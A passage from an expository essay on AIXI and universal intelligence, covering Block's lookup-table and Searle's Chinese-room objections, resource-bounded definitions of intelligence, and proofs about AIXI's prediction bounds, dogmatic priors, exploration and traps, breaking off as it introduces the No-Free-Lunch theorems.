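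Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Block supports it with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by relaying each one's moves to the other. Anyone who learns this stops thinking of Jones as a genius, and Block thinks we should treat the table the same way, because its programmers thought of all its jokes. He adds that a table formed by cosmic accident, without programmers, would be just as unintelligent, because its processing is so elementary. He says it lacks a "richness" that he suspects has something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, though he admits he cannot say much more. He does not require a mind to work like a human one, and would call Martians with quite different brains intelligent.

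*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his lookup-table machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If this is right, a strict enough behavioural standard would exclude the machine, and Block's objection applies only to the standard he chose.

### A table that acts like AIXI

Block's original lookup table is a weaker objection to universal intelligence than to the Turing test, because a machine that can only converse would get a low universal intelligence score, as Deep Blue does. However, Block extends the idea to a robot that acts as intelligently as a person in every situation. He imagines Martians whose eyes, like film cameras, produce a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such series are possible in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each.

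The extension is even easier in Hutter's framework, where a policy already amounts to a table with one action for every possible history. With two possible percepts and a lifetime of 100 cycles, the table needs 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 entries, about 10³⁰. If each entry held the action that AIXI would take, the table would behave exactly like AIXI in every environment for those 100 cycles and collect the same rewards, so any measure based only on behaviour would have to give both the same score.

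Legg and Hutter accept this. They call their approach "unabashedly functional" and say that they "simply do not care" whether an agent runs a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They care whether the machine can solve a huge range of problems. Their informal definition alone does not imply this view. The engineer R. R. Gudwin, whom they quote, also describes intelligence as success in many different environments, but he thinks a test of it has to examine a system's architecture as well as its behaviour.

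Block's argument shows at most that a high score is not sufficient for intelligence. It does not show that AIXI is unintelligent, because AIXI does not work like Block's look-up table. Block says that a machine equipped with general principles of learning and problem solving would have an intelligence of its own, whoever designed it. AIXI learns from its percepts and plans ahead, and Hutter did not choose its actions in advance. David Dowe and A. R. Hajek proposed to rule out look-up tables by also requiring a machine to have a compressed representation of its subject. AIXI does well on that condition, since it gives the most weight to the shortest programs that fit what it has seen.

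The table and AIXI are still alike in that the table applies a trivial rule to every possible conversation and AIXI applies a short rule to every possible program. Block considers whether "very simple processes operating over enormous memories" might be typical of unintelligent machines that pass the test, but he ends up doubting that such machines have any interesting kind of processing in common. He gives no criterion of richness precise enough to decide whether AIXI's processing is rich enough.

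### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote software that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, it could output the answer that he had not eaten it. Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story, and John Searle argued against this claim.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and what he returns the answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, even though he does not know that the story is about a restaurant.

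The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out Searle's reasoning in three lines. "Strong AI" is his name for the view he is attacking.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and do all the work in his head. He would then be the entire system, and he still would not understand Chinese.

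According to a later version of the reply, running the program creates a second mind, much as a game console can run two characters who know different things. The philosopher David Cole points out that people outside could ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or what the speaker had for breakfast, and the answers would not be Searle's. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is somebody other than Searle, and his ignorance proves nothing about that person. Searle thinks this begs the question, because the only reason to believe in the second mind is that the answers are good. He has a point, but his argument still does not justify the step from "I do not understand" to "nothing here understands".

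Others suggest putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can connect words with things. Such a robot is closer to AIXI, which acts on its environment and may receive camera images. Searle replies that the camera would only give the man in the room more symbols he doesn't understand.

The Chinese room argument needs two additions before it counts against AIXI's intelligence. First, it must be extended to uncomputable operations, because Searle writes about programs and no program computes AIXI exactly. This is easy to do, since AIXI's definition also consists of formal operations on symbols, and anyone who thinks such operations cannot produce meaning is unlikely to make an exception for uncomputable ones. Second, it needs the premise that intelligence requires understanding, which Searle does not argue for. He wants to show that programs alone do not produce understanding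 or other mental states, and he says he has no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind. So a person can accept his argument, conclude that AIXI would understand nothing, and still call it intelligent.

Legg and Hutter reply to Searle much as they reply to Block. If understanding makes no difference to an agent's measurable performance, it is of no practical concern to them, and they are not sure how anyone would define it. If it does, their measure already includes that difference, because it covers performance in every well-defined situation.

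### Consciousness, creativity and emotion

They give the same answer to the complaint about consciousness, creativity and emotion. They do not deny that these exist, but they want to build powerful and flexible machines, and these qualities matter to that aim only as far as they affect performance. They expect creativity, suitably defined, to help an agent adapt to challenging environments, and allow that emotions might help too. Legg goes a little further in his thesis, saying that for anyone who accepts that these properties affect performance, universal intelligence is "in part a test for these properties".

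That claim is too strong, because a score measures the effects of creativity, and other causes can have the same effects. The table of AIXI's actions would get the same score as AIXI without learning or planning anything, and AIXI itself might match a creative person by enumeration. This is no problem for someone who values creativity for its products, but anyone who means a particular way of arriving at ideas can fairly object that the score does not test for it.

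Consciousness is a harder case, since people disagree about whether it affects behaviour at all. Legg and Hutter consider what would follow if somebody proved an upper limit on the universal intelligence of any machine that people could build, and humans then scored above it. Humans would have to contain some incomputable element, which Legg and Hutter suggest might be consciousness. They knew of no such limit. If consciousness has no effect on behaviour, their measure leaves it out by design, and no score could show whether a system has the awareness that some critics consider part of intelligence.

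Critics also raise the reverse case, intelligence without achievement. Legg mentions a person thinking in a dark room, and the physicist Stephen Hawking disconnected from his wheelchair and talking computer. He answers that when we call someone intelligent, we mean that they would show it under some reasonable test. The test may need to be oral for a blind person, or include a bribe for a bored child. Block agrees on this point, since he writes of a capacity to respond sensibly.

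### Whose concept is it?

Legg argues more broadly that a technical term need not match everyday speech. A person who feels full of energy on a spring morning does not mean quite what a physicist means by energy, and nobody thinks physics is wrong because of that. Legg also tells the story of the astronomer Simon Newcomb, a prominent sceptic about heavier-than-air flight. When aeroplanes were already in regular use, Newcomb accepted that they moved through the air at great speed but would not call it flying. Everyone else extended the word to cover aeroplanes, and Legg expects the same to happen with "intelligence".

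These comparisons support Legg and Hutter's right to use "intelligent" for performance, but they do not show that Block or Searle is mistaken about the concept each has in mind. Block anticipated the charge that he was inventing a new meaning. He replied that the ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances, which is why people change their minds about Jones when they learn how he produces his brilliant chess. Learning how an aeroplane's engine works, by contrast, does not make anyone doubt that it flies. The two sides disagree about whether "intelligent" depends only on what a system does, as "flies" does, or also on how the system does it, as "plays brilliant chess" does.

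Legg and Hutter could say that Jones is a poor example, since he would be exposed as soon as one of the grandmasters went home, and he would score lower on their measure because his performance is narrow. That is a good answer to the case of Jones, but not to a table with an entry for every history. Block's paper contains no argument that would compel someone who considers such a table intelligent to reconsider, while anyone who denies that it is intelligent has no reason to accept a behavioural definition. AIXI is intelligent on Legg and Hutter's concept and has a fair claim to be on Block's, but it is not intelligent if intelligence requires understanding and Searle is right about symbols.

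### Doing well with limited resources

A critic can accept that performance is what counts and still ask what resources it required. Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Ray Kurzweil defined it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, wrote that the task of intelligence is to "avert the ever-present threat of the exponential ...".

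AIXI does nothing to avoid a combinatorial explosion. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, each cycle multiplies the number of possible futures by four, so a lifetime of 100 cycles has about 10⁶⁰ possible futures. For each one, AIXI adds up the weights of infinitely many programs. Genewein and colleagues report that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. Breakthroughs came from better search methods, which used rules of thumb, simplified models and quick estimates of how good a position is. A critic may well think that intelligence consists of these shortcuts, which AIXI neither needs nor uses.

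AIXI meets only half of Wang's definition. Its knowledge is insufficient at the start, but its computing power never is.

In 2006 Ben Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", without mentioning computing resources. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) he added a second measure, which divides an agent's success at each goal by the computing resources it uses. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 using 1,000 units of computation and another scores 0.3 using 100. The first does three times as well, but the second has the higher ratio, at 0.003 against 0.0009. AIXI's ratio would be zero, because its computation has no limit. Goertzel also kept a measure without the division, so he can call the first agent more capable and the second more efficient.

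François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition takes into account how much the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. Chollet argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a designer can produce any amount of it with built-in knowledge or endless practice. This is a clearer reason for Block's verdict than Block's own, since the table acquires no skill and its programmers put all of it there beforehand. Chollet's formula does not penalise AIXI for its enormous search, however, because it counts only prior knowledge and experience against a system. He mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible alternatives, but leaves them out.

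### Efficient with data

AIXI's defenders say that it is efficient in the way that matters for learning. Legg and Hutter point out that their measure rewards agents that learn quickly from past data, which they call "data efficient", since an agent that finds the right action sooner has longer to benefit from it. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the limit of data efficiency for any intelligent system, because Solomonoff's method, which AIXI uses to predict, makes the fewest errors on average over all computable environments.

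The average uses the universal prior, which matters when comparing AIXI with people. Suppose the true rule takes thirty more bits to state than a rival that treats the data as coin tosses. The true rule then starts with about a billionth of the rival's weight. Each correct prediction of a yes-or-no event doubles its relative weight, so it needs thirty of them to equal the rival's. A child whose brain evolved to expect such rules might need only two or three. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that a more specialised method may beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks, and that AIXI's advantage appears as the set becomes broader. On Chollet's definition, that head start would count against the child because it is prior knowledge.

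### Should the definition include cost?

Legg and Hutter think adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, every real agent faces them and the definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable, somebody might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to call the astonishing machines built with it unintelligent. They add that we do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. If a rat had human abilities, we would not consider it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

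The first half of this argument does not work for Legg and Hutter's own measure, because the environment waits while the agent thinks. An agent that spends a century on each action gets the same score as one that takes the same actions in a second each. In the real world the slow agent would not survive, so adding a clause about time to the definition would change the ranking even of agents that people could build, and would certainly change the verdict on AIXI. Legg and Hutter suggest turning their definition into a practical test by using a version of complexity that includes running time. That would make slow environments count as more complex, but it would not penalise the agent for its own thinking time.

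The rat example is a good objection to treating a ratio like Goertzel's as the whole of intelligence. It does not apply to Wang, who claims only that intelligence is a way of coping with scarcity, not that a smaller brain makes its owner cleverer. The argument about powerful new computers assumes that performance is what counts, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that.

Block warns that anyone who puts efficiency into the definition of intelligence has already agreed that inner workings matter, because two agents can behave identically while using very different amounts of computation. The requirement is also hard to state. If an intelligent system must avoid exponential search, people may not qualify, since the human mind may only delay the exponential growth for long enough to serve its purposes. If delaying it is sufficient, some version of the table might qualify in a short conversation.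 Block also imagines a computer that reproduces a person's behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in their body. He thinks this computer would not be intelligent even though it might need no exponential search, so efficiency is not the richness he found missing in the table.

Much of this disagreement is about which quantity to call intelligence. Legg and Hutter agree that a key goal of AI is to get the most intelligence from each unit of computation, but they give that quantity a different name. The choice of name does not settle whether AIXI is the right ideal for an agent with limited computation. A chess player with ten seconds left on the clock may do better with a rule of thumb than with the first ten seconds of an exhaustive search. The best policy for a limited agent need not resemble a cut-down AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues list other theories that build the limits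 in from the start. In one of them, by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, the agent has to weigh the benefit of a better decision against the information processing needed to reach it.

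## Proofs of what AIXI achieves and where it fails

AIXI might fall short of Hutter's claims even with unlimited computing power. In 2003 he expected it to be universally optimal, meaning that it would solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task, and that no other program could do so in significantly fewer cycles of interaction. Over the next twelve years, he and others proved parts of this claim and refuted others. Most of the proofs in AIXI's favour concern what it eventually predicts, while most of those against it concern its actions.

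### At most K mistakes

Solomonoff's theory describes a predictor that only watches a sequence of bits, using the universal prior to guess each bit before it appears. If a K-bit program prints the whole sequence, the predictor makes at most K wrong guesses, however long the sequence is. Leike and Hutter (2015) use this bound in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For a 100-bit program, the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes, even over a trillion bits.

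The proof uses the total weight of all the programs that agree with the bits so far. This weight starts at no more than 1, and each new bit multiplies it by the probability that the predictor gave to that bit. The predictor always guesses the more probable bit, so whenever it is wrong, it had given the true bit a probability of at most one half, and the total weight falls by at least half. But the weight can never fall below 2⁻ᴷ, because the K-bit program that prints the sequence contributes that much by itself. So the predictor can be wrong at most K times.

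Solomonoff's general theorem also covers random sequences. Let μₜ be the true probability that the next bit is 0, and let ξₜ be the predictor's estimate. In Hutter's version, up to a constant that does not depend on the environment,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\left[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\right]\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$$

where E stands for the average over the sequences that the environment might produce. If K is 100, the right-hand side is about 35. A step on which the estimate is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so on average there can be only about 3,500 steps with an error that large, out of infinitely many.

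Hutter also compared the mistakes of Solomonoff's predictor with those of an informed predictor that knows the true probabilities. If the informed predictor expects to make L mistakes, Solomonoff's predictor expects to make at most

$$2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+2\sqrt{L\,\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)}$$

more. Suppose again that K is 100, and that the sequence is noisy enough for the informed predictor to be wrong one time in ten. Over 10,000 predictions it makes about 1,000 mistakes, and Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 665 more. Over a million predictions the figures are 100,000 and about 5,400, so the extra mistakes affect only half a percent of predictions. Hutter concluded that, computing time aside, the problem of predicting sequences had a universal solution.

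The choice of universal machine hardly affects the bound on mistakes. If the translator between two machines is seven bits long, switching machines raises the bound by at most seven.

### What carries over to an agent

AIXI inherits part of this. Hutter proved that its predictions converge to the true probabilities for the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter stated the result in terms of reward. As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of the reward the policy will bring converges to the true value with probability 1. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that Bayesian predictions like these converge even where the future differs from the past, as long as the true world is among the hypotheses.

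The guarantee is on-policy, so it doesn't cover actions AIXI doesn't try. An agent that always turns left at a junction can learn to predict the left-hand road perfectly and stay wrong about the right-hand road forever. It needs good predictions about both roads to choose well between them.

An agent also cannot expect to make only K mistakes. Hutter's example is an environment in which one action out of a very large number earns reward and nothing indicates which. A lock with a 20-bit code is one such environment. Its complexity is only about 20 bits, plus a fixed amount for the mechanism, because a program that describes the lock needs little besides the code. A predictor that repeatedly watched someone else enter the code would make roughly 20 mistakes. An agent that has to find the code must try one after another, and in the worst case it fails 1,048,575 times before reaching the right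 one, whatever order it chooses. That is close to 2ᴷ mistakes instead of K. The difference arises because the predictor sees the right bit after a wrong guess, whereas the agent eliminates only one code out of about a million.

This is not a flaw in AIXI, since every agent without inside information faces the same search. The number of tries also falls sharply once the agent's percepts contain information about the lock. An agent that has read the code on a scrap of paper may need only a few tries.

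In another of Hutter's examples, the first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward in every later cycle, or to "hell", with none. In one environment, action 1 leads to heaven and action 0 to hell; in the other, the reverse is true. An agent that does not know which environment it is in will choose wrongly in one of them and can never recover. AIμ, which knows its environment, gets full reward in both. So no agent can come close to AIμ's total reward in every computable environment.

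### Success where success is possible

A fairer demand is that AIXI should succeed wherever some agent could. Hutter proved a theorem of this form in 2002 for a Bayesian agent that plans as AIXI does but gives weight only to the environments in a given class. A policy is self-optimising for the class if, in each of those environments, its average reward per cycle approaches that of the informed agent. If any such policy exists, then the Bayesian agent is self-optimising too.

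A simple case is the bandit problem, a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. A player could try every machine at longer and longer intervals and otherwise play the one with the best record. That policy is self-optimising, so the theorem applies, and the Bayesian agent does as well in the long run without being given a schedule of trials. Hutter's list of suitable classes also includes repeated games, classification tasks, prediction problems and ergodic Markov decision processes. In an ergodic process the agent can always get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

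The theorem does not apply to AIXI itself. AIXI considers all computable environments, including the heaven-and-hell pair, so no policy is self-optimising for the whole class. The agents in the theorem also have a large advantage because they know which class their environment belongs to. AIXI, unlike an agent that has only ever considered slot machines, can avoid the second lever because pulling it might end the world.

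### Two guarantees that come with the definition

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is because AIXI maximises a weighted average of its expected rewards over all environments, and every weight is above zero. A policy that did better somewhere and worse nowhere would have a higher average, which is impossible. Hutter presented Pareto optimality as necessary but not sufficient for an agent to be optimal.

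AIXI's top score for universal intelligence also follows from the definitions alone. Whatever weights a measure gives to environments, the agent that maximises reward under those weights gets the top score, so the score is informative only if the weights are good. Leike and Hutter describe a measure that gives 99.9% of the weight to one environment, in which the first action leads to heaven or hell. Every policy that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and every other policy scores below 0.001. The agent that maximises reward under these weights gets the top score, but nobody would call it highly intelligent for getting one action right.

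Despite this, Hutter considered treating AIXI as "optimal by construction", much as statisticians widely regard the usual Bayesian solution to the slot-machine problem as optimal, though other approaches have their defenders. That solution starts by treating every payout rate as equally likely and then maximises expected winnings. AIXI does the same, except that it follows Occam's razor and gives simpler environments more weight. Calling AIXI optimal on these grounds is reasonable for someone who already accepts the weights, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept them.

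### AIXI stops exploring

Hutter needed a guarantee about AIXI's performance in the true environment, and he conjectured that AIXI was asymptotically optimal, at least on average, in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau (2010) refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* by proving that AIXI can be suboptimal. He extended the result to agents that look infinitely far ahead and to every fixed choice of starting weights.

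Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. They found this surprising because researchers normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploring and using what it knows in a principled way. Once AIXI stops exploring, it cannot discover that it has missed something better.

They then asked whether any agent could do better, using two standards. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent gets arbitrarily close to the informed agent's value and stays there. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent need only match the informed agent on average over time, so it can keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

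The strong standard is impossible to meet. Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses an environment with two actions, "up", which gives a reward of ½, and "down", which gives nothing. If an agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per cycle and is strongly asymptotically optimal, it must at some point stop playing down six times in a row, because each such run loses a fixed share of the value it could have had. A second environment differs only in that, after that point, the sixth down in a row and every further down give a reward of 1. An agent that kept playing down there would get five zeros followed by endless ones, which is worth 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.5 for playing up. But the original agent no longer plays six downs in a row, so it sees exactly what it saw in the first environment and keeps getting ½.

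Some agents can meet the weak standard. Lattimore and Hutter constructed one for the case where rewards are discounted by a fixed factor per cycle. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts as if the first one that fits its experience were true. At cycle t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t cycles. The share of time spent on these bursts shrinks towards zero, so in the long run they barely affect its average performance. But the bursts never stop and keep getting longer, so any sequence of actions that would expose an error eventually occurs in one of them. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1.

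AIXI therefore fails at a task that another agent can do. That agent is uncomputable, as AIXI is, but Lattimore and Hutter showed that it has to be. For any deterministic agent that a program can run, another program can compute the agent's next action and give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent then gets no reward, when it could have got 1 in every cycle. Being uncomputable is an advantage here, because no computable environment can predict AIXI's actions in this way.

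The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Hutter had seen some appeal in a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age, since people of age k seem to plan for about the next k years. Lattimore and Hutter proved that even the weak standard is impossible for one such agent. A reward might be hidden behind a sequence of actions as long as the agent's life so far, and repeatedly checking for such rewards would take up too much of that life.

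### A third hypothesis

The ten-step example from the first section shows how a single belief can stop exploration. L gives a reward of 0.5 per step. R gives 0 under hypothesis A and 1 under hypothesis B. Now add hypothesis C, under which L still gives 0.5 but playing R even once means zero reward forever. Give C a weight of 0.5, A a weight of 0.4 and B a weight of 0.1, so that A is still four times as likely as B.

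With ten steps left, the agent earns 5 by playing L throughout. If it tries R first, it collects 10 if B is true, 4.5 if A is true and nothing if C is true. Trying R first therefore earns an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 2.8.

Without C, trying R was worthwhile if the agent had enough time left, but with C more time doesn't help. Over n steps, playing L earns 0.5n and trying R earns 0.3n − 0.2, which is lower for every n, so the agent plays L for the rest of its life.

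The agent also learns nothing from choosing L, because A, B and C all predict that L pays 0.5. Each payment leaves their weights at exactly 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, so after a million steps the agent still avoids R. If B is true, the agent has earned half of what it could have, even though it predicted every one of its rewards correctly.

A weight of 0.5 is more than C needs. If A stays four times as likely as B, the number of steps that must remain for R to be worth trying depends on C's weight as follows.

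| Weight of C | R is worth trying with |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 4 steps left |
| 0.1 | more than 9 steps left |
| 0.15 | more than 34 steps left |
| 1/6 or more | no number of steps |

At a weight of 1/6, C is as likely as B, so under the universal prior its program is the same length as B's and two bits longer than A's. In this small example, then, a machine does not have to be very strange to end exploration permanently.

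Now suppose there is also a hypothesis D, as likely as C, under which taking R once brings full reward forever. Together, C and D make R worth 0.5 per step on average, the same as L, so they cancel out and the agent tries R when more than four steps are left, as it did at the beginning. The harm therefore comes from an imbalance between hypotheses that predict bad results from an action and hypotheses that predict good ones, and how well these balance depends on the machine.

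### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter proved that the imbalance can be arbitrarily bad. For any computable policy, such as "always do nothing", there is a universal machine on which AIXI follows that policy as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above some tiny amount. They call the resulting starting weights a dogmatic prior, because AIXI sticks to an arbitrary policy to avoid the hell it expects if it deviates.

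The proof builds hypothesis C on a larger scale. Let π be the chosen policy, ξ an ordinary universal prior, and ε a small number such as 0.01. Rewards are scaled so that the best possible value is 1.

1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν gives zero reward for ever. Because π is computable, ν is among the environments that AIXI considers.
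2. Form new starting weights by mixing the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The prior ξ′ gives every computable environment a weight above zero, so it is a universal prior like any other. It mixes ξ with an environment ν that makes the same predictions as ξ while the agent follows the policy π, but gives no reward once the agent departs from π. While the agent follows π, no percept changes their relative weights, and ν keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight, or about 99% when ε = 0.01. Departing from π earns nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is slightly less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π if doing so is worth more than ε.

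With ε at 0.01, AIXI departs from the policy its dogmatic prior favors only if it expects that policy to bring no more than 1% of the best possible reward. Leike and Hutter apply the result to a prediction task that pays 1 for each correct bit. If the prior favors a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. An agent that considers only its next reward does succeed at prediction, however, because threats about later rewards don't affect its choices.

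Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine can run an ordinary machine's programs with only −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is seven bits when ε is 0.01. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs enough extra bits to describe the policy and ε, which are few if the policy is simple. Seven extra bits lead to at most seven more mistakes by Solomonoff's predictor, but they can make AIXI do nothing for its whole lifetime. The theorem that makes the choice of machine unimportant for prediction has no counterpart for agents.

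### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random or never acts at all. If a rival policy supposedly improves on a given policy, the two must choose different actions after some shared history. One can then define an environment that reproduces that history and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the given policy's action, and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse there, so it is not a Pareto improvement.

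Universal intelligence depends just as heavily on the choice of machine. If the measure uses one machine and AIXI uses another, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. One can also keep AIXI fixed and choose a measure that gives nearly all its weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while agents that begin differently score close to 1. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores very close to the maximum.

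Leike and Hutter concluded that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". They allowed that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a choice of machine. Hutter was helping to overturn his own earlier claim.

Nobody has managed to define a "natural" machine, so we can't exclude the machines designed to cause trouble by requiring a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and looked for weights that would stay stable under repeated simulation, but no such weights exist. If we instead required that the machine and some reference machine can imitate each other with short translators, somebody would still have to choose the reference machine, and the seven-bit figure suggests that the translators would have to be very short.

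### Whether the caution is a fault

AIXI's defenders can reply that its behaviour is still reasonable. A universal machine works like a language, and an idea that takes one word in one language may take a paragraph in another. Choosing a machine therefore gives the agent some knowledge about which ideas to take seriously. The agent in the example believes there is an even chance that R will destroy everything, so it is right to leave R alone, and doing otherwise would mean acting against its own beliefs. Orseau came to a similar view of his own theorem. His second paper on the subject, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), describes AIXI's behaviour as suboptimal in a certain sense but "still the most rational one".

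A designer could also correct AIXI's mistaken beliefs. Its predictions remain accurate for whatever actions it does take, so the designer could make it play R once, or start it with a history in which R has already been played. If R gives a reward of 1, that immediately rules out hypotheses A and C. But AIXI won't run the dangerous experiment on its own.

This is a good answer to the charge that AIXI is irrational, but it doesn't rescue the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent *unbiased* agent. An agent whose machine contains knowledge is biased, and how well it behaves depends on whether that knowledge is true. The dogmatic prior hardly counts as knowledge, since it consists of a groundless threat that the agent can never check. The reply also leaves very little that is true of AIXI whatever the machine. Leike and Hutter proved that for every policy, there is some machine on which AIXI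 with a finite lifetime follows that policy, so calling an agent AIXI without naming the machine tells us almost nothing about how it will behave.

Designers might be able to turn this dependence on the choice of machine to their advantage. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate version of the universal predictor on it. Such a system would start with a great deal of tested knowledge about our world, and the dangers it predicted would have at least some connection with real ones.

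### Agents that explore more

Other researchers changed the agent instead of the machine. In 2013 Tor Lattimore defined BayesExp, which adds exploration to a Bayesian agent like AIXI. For every universal machine, this modified agent has the guarantee Hutter had hoped for, weak asymptotic optimality in every computable environment, including random ones.

Optimistic agents act on whichever hypothesis not yet ruled out predicts the most reward. In the example with A, B and C, an optimist assumes that B is true and plays R on the first step. If the predicted reward doesn't come, it rules out B and acts on the remaining hypothesis that predicts the most reward. Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2012 that agents of this kind are asymptotically optimal.

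Thompson sampling lies between optimism and AIXI's caution. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. With weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 for A, B and C, it draws B one time in ten and plays R. The chance that it has still not tried R after 44 draws is below 1%. If B is true, the Thompson sampler almost certainly finds out, while AIXI never does. In every computable environment, the expected gap between the sampler's value and the best value still open to it shrinks to zero. If the environment also allows the agent to recover from its mistakes, the total reward it loses compared with an informed agent grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per cycle also shrinks to zero.

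Orseau introduced knowledge-seeking agents, which go further and pursue information instead of reward. They explore very well, and Leike and Hutter mention them as a model for the component that AIXI lacks. But they are not a substitute for AIXI, because an agent whose only goal is information has no reason to use what it has learned to win a game or earn a reward.

### Traps

All these agents lose by exploring if hypothesis C is true. The optimist loses everything on the first step, and the Thompson sampler almost certainly does so within 44 draws, while AIXI keeps earning 0.5.

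Asymptotic optimality ignores this difference because it compares the agent with the best that anyone could do from the agent's present situation, and in hell no policy does better than any other. Lattimore and Hutter say that an agent which walks into an inescapable hell counts as optimal from then on, and they think this is unavoidable for learning in environments where mistakes can be permanent. Leike and Hutter add that an agent could even become weakly asymptotically optimal by steering into traps, where the optimal policy is simple because the agent's actions no longer make a difference. They also note that BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

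The proofs that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal are therefore less damaging than they seem. They show that AIXI can miss rewards that a bolder agent would find, but not that the bolder agent is more intelligent, since it meets the standard partly by ignoring dangers that a sensible person would respect. Someone who eats every mushroom in the forest will learn more about mushrooms than someone who avoids the unfamiliar ones, but will probably be poisoned. The dogmatic prior is a more serious problem because under it AIXI will follow a foolish policy for life even if the environment is perfectly safe.

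In Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, every agent without prior information fails in one of the two environments, however clever it is. An online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a paper on the hazards of exploration, describes a fundamental trade-off between learning and staying safe. According to that discussion, a Bayesian agent picks a better point on this trade-off than an asymptotically optimal agent does, but it is not guaranteed to pick the right one, because how much it explores depends entirely on its prior. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality for a generally intelligent agent would be.

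The same discussion proposes "parenting", in which somebody who already knows the environment helps the agent through it. In the example with A, B and C, a teacher could truthfully report that R is harmless. If AIXI had already learned from its percepts that the teacher's reports are reliable, this report would eliminate hypothesis C. The weights of A and B would then return to 0.8 and 0.2, and AIXI would try R whenever more than four steps remained. However, a sufficiently dogmatic prior could stop AIXI from listening to the teacher.

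## The No-Free-Lunch theorems

How well AIXI learns depends on its starting weights. In the 1990s David Wolpert studied the extreme case in which every possible problem has equal weight. He proved that all learning methods then perform equally well on average, and he and William Macready proved the same for search methods. These results are the No-Free-Lunch theorems, and some critics conclude from them that a universally intelligent agent is impossible.

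### Learning from examples

In Wolpert's 1996 theorem for learning, a learner sees the labels of some items and guesses the rest. Suppose there are three items, each labeled 0 or 1, and the learner has seen the first two labels.

| Labels seen | Possible labellings | Guessing 0 is right for | Guessing 1 is right for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 01 | 010, 011 | 010 | 011 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
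| 11 | 110, 111 | 110 | 111 |

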